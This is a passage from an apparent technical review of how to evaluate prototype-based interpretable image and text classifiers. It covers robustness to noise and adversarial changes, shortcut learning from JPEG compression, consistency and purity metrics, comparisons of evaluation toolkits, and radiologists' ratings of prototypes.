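In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) had already attacked PrototypeDL, an early model that compares a whole image with 15 prototypes. Their search moved an image farther from the prototypes of its own class and closer to the others, and penalised any change of label.

In one case, a handwritten 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, while the two prototypes of a 2 were at 1.29 and 1.12. The model still labelled the image a 2, which is possible because its last layer combines the distances to all 15 prototypes. Across the test set, the attacked images were about as close to the prototypes of some wrong digit as to those of the right one.

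The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly ten times the limit in the bird experiment, and a person could probably see the changes. The digits remained readable, but the result is weaker evidence about invisible changes.

The study also showed that one robustness measure tests the wrong part of the model. It compares the change in the final weights with the change in the features those weights multiply. PrototypeDL's weights are fixed after training, so it automatically gets a perfect score. Yet Zheng and colleagues changed its explanations by attacking the earlier stage, where the network turns pixels into distances. A stability test must therefore change the input and measure how much the explanation shown to the user changes.

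### Compression as a hidden clue

In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all the training photographs of those species in the JPEG format at 20 per cent quality. This could happen by accident, without an attacker, if a laboratory collected some species from one archive and the rest from another. Compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice, but here they were a clue to the species because they ruled out half of the possible answers.

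The researchers tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the original photographs. They then trained new networks on photographs that each had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, whatever the species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone | Half the species compressed: matching test set | Half the species compressed: original test set | Random compression: matching test set | Random compression: original test set |
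|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 74.70 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 76.58 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 74.59 | 76.30 |

The two test sets contain identical photographs of the 100 uncompressed species, so the whole fall in accuracy from 80.19 to 44.75 per cent must come from the other 100. Accuracy on those species fell by about 71 points because the network relied heavily on the compression artefacts to recognise them.

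The explanations did not reveal that the match scores depended on image compression. For a compressed photograph, the network displayed plausible matches between parts of birds. When the researchers supplied the original photograph, the scores of those matches dropped sharply, although the patches looked the same. Some scores fell proportionally more than others, so different prototypes ranked highest. A user who saw only the compressed photographs would have concluded that the network recognised heads and wings.

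A good heat map could highlight the yellow square on the stop signs, but no box can single out compression, because it affects every part of a photograph. An evaluator can discover such a clue only by changing it, so ordinary changes to the input test for shortcuts as well as stability.

Random compression during training removed most of the problem. Accuracy became nearly equal on the two test sets, and on the original photographs it was within 2 points of the accuracy of networks trained without compression. The scores of the top prototypes also became much more stable, though they still changed somewhat. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from charts of one photograph per backbone.

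### A stability score

To compare networks, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when an explanation has changed. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use the body parts marked in the bird dataset. They place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where a prototype matches best, and list the marked parts inside it. Then they add noise to the photograph and make a new list. The match is stable if the two lists are identical. The stability score is

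S = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/|Iⱼ|) Σₓ 1{oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ)}

where M is the number of prototypes, Iⱼ is the set of test images from prototype j's class, oⱼ(x) is the list of parts for image x, and ξ is the noise. The term in curly brackets counts as 1 if the lists are identical and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the average share of photographs on which a prototype keeps its list of parts.

The main version uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the supplement, Huang and colleagues try two variations. One replaces the random noise with projected gradient descent. The other keeps the random noise but requires the old and new boxes to overlap by at least 80 per cent, which a sideways shift of more than 8 pixels would break. These are the scores in per cent with ResNet-34:

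| Model | Random noise, same parts | Adversarial noise, same parts | Random noise, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 36.5 | 41.4 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Huang and colleagues' revised ProtoPNet | 72.1 | 60.8 | 70.4 |

Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another. Random noise changed the list for a standard ProtoPNet in nearly half of all cases, and the adversarial search changed it in about three-quarters.

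The rule can be too strict or too lenient. If the box contains the beak, forehead and crown before the noise but only the beak and forehead afterwards, the match counts as unstable, even though the box may have moved only a few pixels. But a prototype that jumps from one patch of sky to another counts as stable, because neither box contains any bird parts. The overlap rule detects this jump, so it is worth reporting both versions.

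The strength of the noise again depends on the scale of the pixel values. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 equals 51 of the 255 steps from black to white, but it equals only 11 or 12 steps when added after the usual rescaling of colours.

The ranking of the models depends on the backbone. With VGG19, ProtoPNet scored 60.4 per cent and TesNet 58.2, but with ResNet-34 TesNet scored higher. The ranking also depends on how the input is changed. ProtoTree has the worst score in the table, yet Nauta and Seifert describe a study in which cropping and rotating photographs changed ProtoPNet's prototypes but not ProtoTree's path through the tree. Published stability scores therefore don't carry over to another network.

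Huang and colleagues found that more accurate models generally had higher stability scores, but accuracy can't replace the test. *OPAL* (2026), which uses the same noise test, describes a prototype network that became markedly less stable, without losing accuracy, when its designers removed two of its mechanisms.

Prototypes can also score high on stability without having a clear meaning. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, one ProtoPNet had a stability score of 68.4 per cent, although fewer than 1 per cent of its prototypes consistently matched the same body part across different photographs.

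### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tomczyk and colleagues report a stability of 93.4 per cent for IsoPartFormer, the highest recent figure, compared with 79.3 per cent for its strongest competitor. This fits their other results, since noise in the rest of the photograph can't affect a part that the network processes alone.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller tested how ordinary image variation affects prototype explanations in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They simultaneously raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5 per cent each, shifted the hue, and added 5 per cent noise, slight blur and mild JPEG compression. They then recorded changes in the score, rank, best-matching location and whole similarity map for each photograph's five strongest prototypes.

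PIP-Net was the steadiest of the three designs that Schlinge and colleagues compared, partly because its training already uses altered views of each patch. Even so, the ranks of its top prototypes changed more than their scores did. They think the top scores are so close together that a tiny difference can reorder them. In ProtoPool, the best-matching location often moved while the broader pattern of similarity stayed about the same, so a box drawn around only that location would exaggerate the instability. Because the changes to the input were all applied together, it is unclear which of them caused these shifts.

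The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) presents a network that looks up the closest prototypes in a stored memory. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, only about 20 per cent of the original top five prototypes remained. But the new prototypes were close to the old ones in latent space, with a similarity of about 90 per cent even at the higher noise level of 0.07. Which figure matters depends on the claim. If a climate scientist says that a day resembles 18 November 1914, that date needs to remain among the top prototypes. A similar date may be acceptable if the claim is only that the day resembles a type of storm pattern. The scientist should still look at the replacements, because Hoffmann and colleagues showed that two things can be close in latent space without looking alike.

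None of these tests would reveal that someone had tampered with the model. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that an attacker with access to training can make a prototype network display misleading explanations.

### Text

Small changes to a text include replacing "breeze" with "wind" or misspelling a word. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) used five automatic attacks that make such changes to test three language models, with and without a prototype layer, on film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. The attacks could query a model but had no access to its internals. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

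The prototype layer lowered the attacks' success rate in all 45 combinations of attack, model and dataset. For example, TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded against the language model BERT on 88.8 per cent of news articles without prototypes and 70.5 per cent with them. The result is impressively consistent, but most of the attacks in that example still worked. Sourati and colleagues also note that training on altered texts helped ordinary models more than prototypes did.

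The advantage may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports that a prototype network for reading ballots was as vulnerable as ordinary networks when vulnerability was measured by accuracy.

Both studies counted changed labels, so they did not test whether the explanations were stable. An evaluator could reuse the same altered texts, keep those whose label stays the same, and count how often the most influential prototype changes. A person should first check that each altered text still means the same thing, because replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change the meaning of a sentence.

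### A procedure

The test should begin with the instrument's own noise. The best evidence of this noise is a pair of recordings of the same thing, such as two scans of one patient taken a few minutes apart. Without such pairs, the evaluator can simulate the noise that specialists expect. Hoffmann and colleagues mention Rayleigh noise in magnetic resonance imaging and speckle in ultrasound. Uniform noise on every pixel would imitate either poorly.

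The noise must be neither too weak nor too strong. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that finding "no effect" is meaningless when the noise is very weak, and that very strong noise destroys the evidence. The experimenters checked both extremes of noise strength before testing any model. They also gave each image a fixed noise pattern and changed only its strength, so differences in results between noise levels could not come from a change in pattern. The same precautions suit prototype networks. An expert who doesn't know the network's answers should confirm that the relevant feature is still visible at the strongest noise level.

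The evaluator then applies each change separately, applies them together, and records four things for every input before and after:

| Record | How to measure a change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether the label changes, and by how much the winning class leads | The label can stay the same while the explanation changes |
| Top prototypes | The share of the original top five that remain | Near-identical prototypes may swap places |
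| Location | The overlap between the old and new boxes | A small shift and a jump to another body part can both count as failures |
| Score | The change as a share of the original score | Different similarity measures have different scales |

Inputs whose predicted label changes need a separate count. Leaving them out would make an unstable network look more stable than it is, since the remaining inputs are the ones it handled best, while including them without comment would mix unstable predictions with unstable explanations. For example, the report might state that the label changed on 12 of 200 inputs and that the top prototype changed on 30 of the other 188.

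An adversarial search can follow, with changes to the input limited to no more than the instrument's own noise. The report should give this limit, the scale of the pixel values, the step size, the number of rounds and the goal of the search. Starting the search from several random points also helps, because a single start may get stuck.

Every percentage needs an interval. If p is the observed share and n the number of inputs, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

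(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The attack moved a prototype on 186 of 200 photographs, or 93 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 88.6 to 95.8 per cent, so the result would be alarming even at the low end. After adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 34 per cent of photographs with one backbone (interval about 28 to 41) and 27 per cent with the other (about 21 to 34). These intervals overlap, so the experiment is weak evidence that one backbone is safer than the other. With only 20 photographs, even 19 successes would give an interval of 76 to 99 per cent.

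The formula assumes independent inputs, so five prototypes on one photograph don't count as five inputs. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. To find out whether the result holds for the design and not just for one trained network, the evaluator has to train several networks and test each one.

### Adversarial inputs in a laboratory

A scientist might object that nobody is attacking a telescope or a weather archive. The harmful pattern in the stomach experiment took 40 rounds of calculation on one photograph, and ordinary noise is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance. Hoffmann and colleagues call the stomach result "not overly surprising" and consider the compression result more relevant to practitioners.

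The objection is right that an attack's success rate of 99.5 per cent doesn't show how often explanations are wrong in normal use, and an evaluator shouldn't reject a network because of that figure alone. A claim that explanations hold up under the scanner's usual noise should be judged by tests with that noise.

"This looks like that" suggests that the network compares visible features. But if the attack leaves a photograph looking the same and moves the prototype's match from a bird's head to its stomach, the score must also depend on something that a person can't see. This matters most where people can't easily spot an absurd match. Anyone can tell a bird's head from its stomach, but a scientist who uses a network to discover an unknown sign of disease can't check the match by eye in the same way.

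Laboratory noise is also partly systematic. A scanner, compression program or processing step leaves the same pattern on every file it handles, and that pattern may coincide with the label, as it did in the compression experiment.

### When the explanation ought to change

The evaluator also needs to test changes that alter the evidence, and should expect the explanation to change with them. Stability alone is not enough, because an explanation that always drew a box at the centre of the photograph would be perfectly stable.

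*Prototype Transformer* (2026) uses this design to test a language model built around prototypes. Some edits add noise that preserves a sentence's meaning, and others change the meaning by altering gender, number or negation. The model should ignore the noise and respond to the changes in meaning. It handled the noise about as well as ordinary models or better, and it responded more reliably to the changes in meaning.

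Tomczyk and colleagues ran a similar test with images by swapping parts between classes. On the datasets of closely related classes, the new part pointed to the class it came from in 57 to 80 per cent of cases and to the photograph's original class in at most 0.5 per cent. The explanation clearly followed the evidence, though in the remaining cases the part pointed to a third class.

Changes that were supposed to be harmless are harder to judge. Suppose that a darker photograph hides the colour of a bird's belly, and the network switches from a belly prototype to a beak prototype. The stability score would count this as a failure, although the new explanation may be correct. The evaluator can check by deleting the belly match in the bright photograph and the beak match in the dark one. If the network needed each match in its respective photograph, both explanations describe the network properly,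 but the claim that it recognises the species by its belly has to be limited to well-lit photographs. If deleting the beak match makes no difference, even when similar prototypes are deleted with it, the new explanation has also failed a test of faithfulness.

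## Measuring whether each prototype keeps one meaning

Suppose a prototype matches a sparrow's beak in 60 photographs and a branch in 40 others. Every box may be in the right place, the predictions may depend on the matches, and the matches may stay the same when noise is added. A scientist could then explain each of the 100 predictions correctly, but the general claim that the network recognises this species by its beak would be false for 40 of them. Users may never notice, because the software illustrates the prototype with the same picture of a beak every time.

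### Landing on the same body part

Huang and colleagues measure this with a consistency score, the percentage of a network's prototypes that land on the same annotated body part in different photographs. The score uses the same lists of parts as their stability score, but compares them across photographs. For prototype j and body part k, let aⱼₖ be the share of photographs of the prototype's species in which the box around the best match contains that part. The score is then

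C = (1/M) Σⱼ 1{maxₖ aⱼₖ ≥ μ}

where μ is the share that counts as consistent, and M and the curly brackets have the same meaning as in the stability score.

Take a species with 30 test photographs, four prototypes and a cut-off of 80 per cent:

| Prototype | Part most often in the box | Photographs | Share | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak | 27 of 30 | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | Left wing | 24 of 30 | 80% | Yes |
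| 3 | Tail | 18 of 30 | 60% | No |
| 4 | Belly | 3 of 30 | 10% | No |

Two of the four pass, so the score is 50 per cent. The score does not reflect how much better prototype 3 does than prototype 4, so an evaluator should report the individual shares as well.

Huang and colleagues redesigned ProtoPNet partly to raise this score, but *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports only 44.6 to 56.3 per cent for their model on the bird photographs, depending on the backbone. The paper's own method scored 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier models on four backbones. Many prototypes therefore fail the test even in networks designed for consistency.

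The test is also easier to pass for some parts than for others. A box of 72 by 72 pixels covers about a tenth of the photograph and can contain the beak, forehead and crown together, so a prototype whose location shifts around the head may still pass. A box fixed at the centre of every photograph is a useful baseline. If that box contains the belly in 80 per cent of photographs, the same rate for a prototype is very little evidence that it consistently detects the belly.

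The PIP-Net paper uses a different measure, purity. As Nauta and Seifert describe it, the evaluator collects the ten image patches most similar to a prototype and calculates the share that contain the most common annotated part. If nine of the ten contain the beak, six the crown and one a wing, purity is 90 per cent. The network's score is the average over its prototypes. PIP-Net reached up to 93 per cent on the birds.

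The two measures can disagree about the same prototype. Prototype 3 in the table landed on the tail in only 60 per cent of photographs, but its ten closest patches could all show tails, which would give it a purity of 100 per cent. Purity describes a prototype's best matches, but the predictions a scientist wants to explain may depend on weaker ones, so a random sample of the matches that contributed to predictions is more representative. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 50 photographs with such matches for each prototype of their own model, ProtoFM, and sorted them by what the prototype had matched. On average, 86 per cent fell into the prototype's most common category.

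Both scores depend on what the annotators chose to label. Nauta and Seifert warn that a prototype for a shade of blue or a speckled texture could have one clear meaning but match many different parts. One of ProtoFM's prototypes mostly matched people who happened to be in the photographs. That meaning is fairly clear, but a list of bird parts doesn't include people.

### Why two patches match

A prototype that always activates on the beak may be responding to the beak's colour in one photograph and its shape in another. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this ambiguity by showing several training patches for each prototype, so that users can look for what the patches share. But users may still pick out a shared property that the network doesn't use.

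Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, test the properties directly. They make five altered copies of each photograph:

- For hue, they shift every colour around the colour wheel.
- For saturation, they blend the photograph with its black-and-white version.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey.
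- For shape, they bend the picture by shifting its pixels along a sine wave.
- For texture, they smooth away fine detail with a noise-removal filter.

They then measure how much each change lowers the match score at the same location. If the score falls from 4.0 to 2.8 after the hue shift and to 3.9 after the bending, hue has an importance of 1.2 and shape 0.1, so the match depends much more on colour than on shape.

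To describe a prototype in general, they average these drops over the training photographs, weighting each drop by the original score. Suppose three photographs score 4, 3 and 0.5, and the hue shift lowers the scores by 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The weighted average is (4 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0) / 7.5, or 0.96. A plain average would be 0.67, because the third photograph would count as much as the others even though it hardly contains the feature.

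Nauta and colleagues applied the test to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes that classified 78.3 per cent of the bird photographs correctly. Saturation and contrast had moderate effects, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. One prototype showed red webbed feet, which a person might read as "webbed feet", but hue mattered most and shape very little. The closest matches from other species also had red feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches included black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye.

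These checks are persuasive because they use photographs of other species, where the two readings of a prototype predict different matches. But they cover only a few prototypes, chosen as illustrations.

The average can also hide a change of meaning. For one prototype, shape was the most important characteristic overall, but some photographs matched it mainly because of hue, texture or contrast. An evaluator can measure this by counting how often the same characteristic causes the largest drop. If shape comes first in 45 of 50 strong matches, "this prototype detects a shape" is a reasonable summary. If it comes first in only 20, the summary is wrong for most of the matches.

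Comparing the five drops is fair only if the changes are equally strong. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strengths until each kind of change moved the training images by the same average distance in latent space, but the strengths still differ for some photographs. A hue shift doesn't alter pure white or grey pixels, so the test could miss a prototype's reliance on white feathers. The changes also overlap, since smoothing a bird's texture can blur its outline. Specialists in other fields would need to choose different properties, since X-rays, for example, have no hue.

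### What three toolkits measure

Nauta and Seifert's Co-12 recipe organises the evaluation of part-prototype image classifiers around 12 properties, such as correctness and compactness. It is a guide to choosing tests, while two later toolkits provide software. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* presents QuanProto, which has 22 metrics for image models. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, which averages nine metrics into an overall score.

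| | Co-12 recipe | QuanProto | ProtoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images | Images: birds, cars and two sets of animals | Intended for several kinds of data, tested on time series |
| Prototypes | Parts of an image | Parts of an image | Whole examples |
| Test for one meaning | Purity, or people's judgements | Annotated parts inside the box | Clustering of examples around the prototype |
| Labels needed for that test | Parts or concepts | Parts | Classes |
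| What "consistency" means | The same explanation from retrained networks | The same part in different images | A small distance between prototypes from retrained networks |

Published consistency scores from QuanProto and ProtoScore are not directly comparable because they measure different properties, as the last row shows. A network could score high in QuanProto because each prototype stays on one part, but low in ProtoScore because retraining produces different prototypes.

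Most of QuanProto's metrics need no part labels. Its scores for overlap with the background need an outline of the object, and its consistency score needs the positions of body parts, so Schlinge and colleagues could calculate these scores only for the birds. The Co-12 recipe also recommends artificial images for which the evaluator knows beforehand which features determine the class. ProtoScore needs neither part labels nor known true prototypes, but it needs a decoder, a network that turns a latent vector back into an input.

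ProtoScore instead uses the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a prototype's average distance from the examples in its own cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. If a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. A high score means that the prototype belongs to a distinct group in latent space, but the examples in that group may still look different to a person, as the stomach experiment showed.

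### Where the scores disagree

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using the same backbone and averages the results over four training runs. All three had low consistency on the bird images. PIP-Net scored slightly higher than the other two, but far lower than its published purity would suggest. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype may show one coherent thing in a single photograph but several different things across the test set.

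They point out that purity uses only the ten closest training images, while their score uses the whole test set. They also gave PIP-Net a grid of 7 by 7 locations instead of its original 28 by 28, which makes its matches coarser. The formula may also lower the score. Huang and colleagues take the highest share for any part, but QuanProto's published formula averages the shares over the list of parts. If the list includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always lands only on the beak scores 1/15, or about 7 per cent, while one whose box always contains five parts scores 33 per cent. An evaluator should therefore check how the code calculates the average before treating a low score as a sign of mixed meanings.

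PIP-Net had the best consistency of the three, but ProtoPNet's highlighted regions overlapped less with the background. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that designs with shared prototypes are more prone to matching backgrounds because many species appear against similar scenery. A prototype could therefore always mean "sky" and still be useless to an ornithologist.

Turbé and colleagues found a sharper conflict on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with exact outlines for the beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. The real bird photographs mark each part only with a point, so the evaluator has to guess how far it extends. The table compares consistency with target sensitivity, which measures whether an explanation picks out the parts that distinguish one class from another. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

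| Model | Consistency | Target sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

PIP-Net's prototypes always matched the same parts, but its explanations did not identify the parts that separated the classes. A scientist could say what each prototype matches and still be wrong about which features distinguish the species. This is good evidence that consistency can't replace tests of faithfulness.

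ProtoViT's score of zero is harder to interpret. Turbé and colleagues report that individual prototypes often matched different parts, which would lower the score. But they count a part as matched only if the prototype's weighted contribution there exceeds 0.1, and ProtoViT spreads its evidence over an average of 504 prototypes. Some contributions may therefore be too small to count, even if the prototype consistently matches the same part. Repeating the test with several thresholds would show how much the score depends on the threshold.

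ProtoScore's total can hide similar conflicts. Monke and colleagues tested two methods, MAP and MSP, on recordings of 200 heartbeats. Three of the five MSP networks scored a perfect 1.00 for correctness, meaning each prototype received the same predicted label as the examples it stood for. The same networks scored 0.00 for representing the data, because no prototype was close enough to the centre of any cluster. Their totals were still middling, from 0.56 to 0.59. Someone who wants to present a prototype as a typical heartbeat should treat the zero as a failure, regardless of the total.

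### Duplicate and collapsed prototypes

A network can also have several prototypes with the same meaning. Two prototypes are duplicates if their vectors are identical, which happens when projection moves both to the same training patch. They have collapsed onto one feature if their vectors differ but they match almost the same thing.

Nauta and colleagues compared the ten prototypes for each of 200 species in their ProtoPNet, a total of 9,000 pairs. They found 63 identical pairs and another 93 that were close enough in latent space to look alike. Most of the near-identical pairs also responded to the same characteristics in the "because" test, but a few differed clearly. Deleting every prototype that looks like another could therefore remove useful information.

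Duplicates make an explanation seem better supported than it is. If two copies of a beak prototype each add 4 points, the user sees two reasons that together are worth 8 points, but both come from a single observation about the beak. Duplicates can also inflate the consistency score, since ten copies of a consistent beak prototype would give a species a score of 100 per cent. Counting prototypes doesn't solve the problem, because a small set can still include a prototype with more than one meaning. Nauta and Seifert describe a classifier that detects "sun or dog" with one prototype for both.

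In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) changed the network to discourage collapse. In one ProtoPNet they examined, six of a species' ten prototypes matched nearly identical wing patterns. Their design, DAPL, processes the backbone's output through ten attention heads, each of which combines information from different locations differently. Every species has ten prototypes, and the network compares each one with the output of a different head. A training penalty pushes each prototype to match its own head's output better than other heads' prototypes do. An optional penalty uses outlines of the birds to discourage matches to the background.

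Lin and Wright evaluate the result with two scores that require part labels. Coverage combines precision, the share of prototypes that land on at least one body part, with recall, the share of body parts that at least one prototype captures:

Coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If eight of ten prototypes land on a part and together they capture six of 15 parts, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4, and Coverage, their harmonic mean, is 0.53. Diversity is 1 minus the average of two quantities: how much prototypes on the same part overlap, and how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. If overlap is 0.3 and unevenness is 0.7, Diversity is 0.5.

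| Model | Accuracy (%) | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1 | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4 | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6 | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with bird outlines | 81.7 | 0.596 | 0.427 |

ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes from different classes, and PixPNet restricts each prototype to a limited area of pixels. PixPNet has the highest Diversity but the lowest Coverage, so neither score is enough alone. The attention heads seem to account for most of DAPL's gain in Coverage, and the outlines account for more than half of its gain in Diversity. The other models were trained without outlines, so comparing them with the plain version of DAPL is fairest.

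The outlines didn't help everywhere. On videos of faces, some of them manipulated, adding outlines lowered DAPL's Coverage from 0.567 to 0.478, still above ProtoPNet's 0.288.

These results support the claim that DAPL's prototypes are spread over more of the bird, but Coverage and Diversity don't measure whether a prototype highlights the same part from one photograph to the next. DAPL's attention heads also mix information between locations, as vision transformers do, so an evaluator should repeat the isolation test before relying on the part labels.

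### Whether the same prototypes return after retraining

A prototype may keep one meaning within a network but disappear after retraining. The computer sets some of the network's starting numbers at random and shuffles the training images, and a number called the seed determines these choices. If a beak prototype appears with one seed and not with others, a scientist can still use it to describe that network, but not to claim that this design, trained on these data, usually learns to recognise the beak.

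To measure recurrence, an evaluator trains several networks with different seeds and identical data and settings. The prototype vectors aren't directly comparable, because each network has its own latent space and the same number in a vector can stand for different things. The evaluator can compare what the prototypes do instead:

1. Merge the duplicates within each network, so that ten copies of one feature don't count as ten recurrences.
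2. Run the same unseen photographs through every network, and record each prototype's activation and best-matching location.
3. For each pair of prototypes from two networks, calculate the correlation between their activations and the average overlap between their boxes. Use only photographs of the relevant species, since any two sparrow prototypes will tend to score higher on sparrows than on gulls.
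4. Pair the prototypes one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm does this.
5. Count a pair as a recurrence if it passes thresholds chosen beforehand, such as a correlation of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.5.

Repeating the count for randomly paired prototypes shows how many recurrences to expect by chance. The "because" test can then check whether the paired prototypes respond to the same characteristics.

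Suppose a beak prototype from the original network recurs in four of five retrained networks. The recurrence rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 38 to 96 per cent. With only five retrained networks, researchers can detect a prototype that rarely recurs, but they can't establish that one nearly always does.

There are few measured results. ProtoScore comes closest to this test. It turns each prototype from a retrained network back into a time series, feeds that series into the original network, and measures how far the output is from the corresponding original prototype. If D is the average distance, the score is e^(−D), so identical prototypes score 1. On the heartbeat recordings, Monke and colleagues report scores of 0.28 to 0.46 for MAP and 0.37 to 0.60 for MSP, which correspond to average distances between 0.51 and 1.27.

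The prototypes clearly moved between runs, but we can't tell from an average distance how many of them recurred. The average might be the same whether two of four prototypes recurred exactly and the others changed completely, or all four shifted moderately. The two methods' scores also can't safely be compared, because distances can have a different scale in MAP's 20-dimensional latent space than in MSP's four-dimensional one.

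Evidence from image models is less direct. Nauta and Seifert mention that ProtoPool's designers found negligible differences between runs in how classes share prototypes, but similar sharing doesn't mean that the prototypes themselves are the same. In the QuanProto experiments, even the number of prototypes PIP-Net used on the birds varied, with a mean of 858 and a standard deviation of 77 over four runs. Those runs also used different portions of the data for training, so the variation doesn't come from the seed alone.

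Interpreting how often a prototype recurs across training runs requires knowing what it matches. A prototype for a scanner mark would probably recur in every run, because the mark is in the training data each time. A prototype that rarely recurs may still show a real sign of disease, if several signs predict the diagnosis equally well and each network learns a different one.

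## Asking domain experts whether the prototypes are meaningful

A prototype that has one consistent meaning and reappears after every retraining may still be irrelevant to the subject under study, so the evaluator has to ask domain experts.

### What experts can and cannot judge

Suppose a network for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) shows a patch with a spiky outline as a prototype of cancer, and matches it to part of a new image. A radiologist can judge whether a spiky outline is a recognised sign of cancer, and whether it is also common in harmless lumps. She can also judge whether the two regions match for a valid reason, such as both having spiky outlines, or are only equally bright.

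The expert can't judge whether the network used the outline. The match score may depend on something she can't see, such as the compression in the bird photographs, or the prototype may have so little weight that the prediction would be the same without it. If she rejects a prototype because it shows a scanner mark, the explanation may still be faithful.

Djoumessi and colleagues studied these questions separately in their work on eye scans. An ophthalmologist judged what the prototypes showed, and the researchers measured what the network used by blacking out parts of the scans.

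Expert review also depends on the software highlighting the right region. For example, an expert shown the standard pictures of ProtoTree's matches would have rejected many of the matches only because the pictures wrongly placed them on the background. Researchers should therefore test the highlighted regions before asking experts to review them.

### How often experts accept the prototypes

Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses in mammograms. A radiologist with 16 years of experience rated each prototype from 1 to 5 for how specific it was to its class. She accepted 50 per cent of the benign prototypes and about 88 per cent of the malignant ones. Carloni suggests that a suspicious outline is easy to see even in a single view, whereas radiologists need two views to judge that a mass is benign.

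*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) reports two radiologists' answers to similar questions about tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. A score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as acceptance.

| What the radiologist accepted | Mammography, one radiologist | Tomosynthesis, radiologist 1 | Tomosynthesis, radiologist 2 |
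|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prototypes | 50% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Malignant prototypes | about 88% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Matches between a prototype and a new image | 20 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| The explanation as a whole | 50% for benign predictions, 89% for malignant | 13 of 22 | 7 of 22 |

Malignant prototypes were the better ones in mammography but the worse ones in tomosynthesis, although both studies used ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone. The numbers are small, since changing one rating among five prototypes moves the share by 20 percentage points. But the contrast is large enough to show that an expert's approval of ProtoPNet on one kind of image shouldn't count as approval on another. Berti and colleagues blame their data, which came from only 101 patients and mixed two types of abnormality.

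The mammography figures also show why a report should give counts. The network kept 11 benign and 18 malignant prototypes. Since 50 per cent of 11 is not a whole number, either Carloni rounded the figure or the radiologist rated only some of the benign prototypes. Carloni also reports average scores of 2.8 for benign prototypes and 4.4 for malignant ones, but describes a calculation that uses each rating as its own weight, so ratings of 1 and 5 would average (1 × 1 + 5 × 5) / (1 + 5), or 4.3, instead of 3.

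Ratings can change just as much when researchers retrain a network on the same kind of data. In *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (Choukali, Amirani and colleagues, 2024), three pathologists independently rated prototypes from microscope images of breast tumours, without knowing which network had produced each one. They used a scale from 0 (not relevant at all) to 3 (completely relevant), and the relevance score is the average rating as a percentage of 3.

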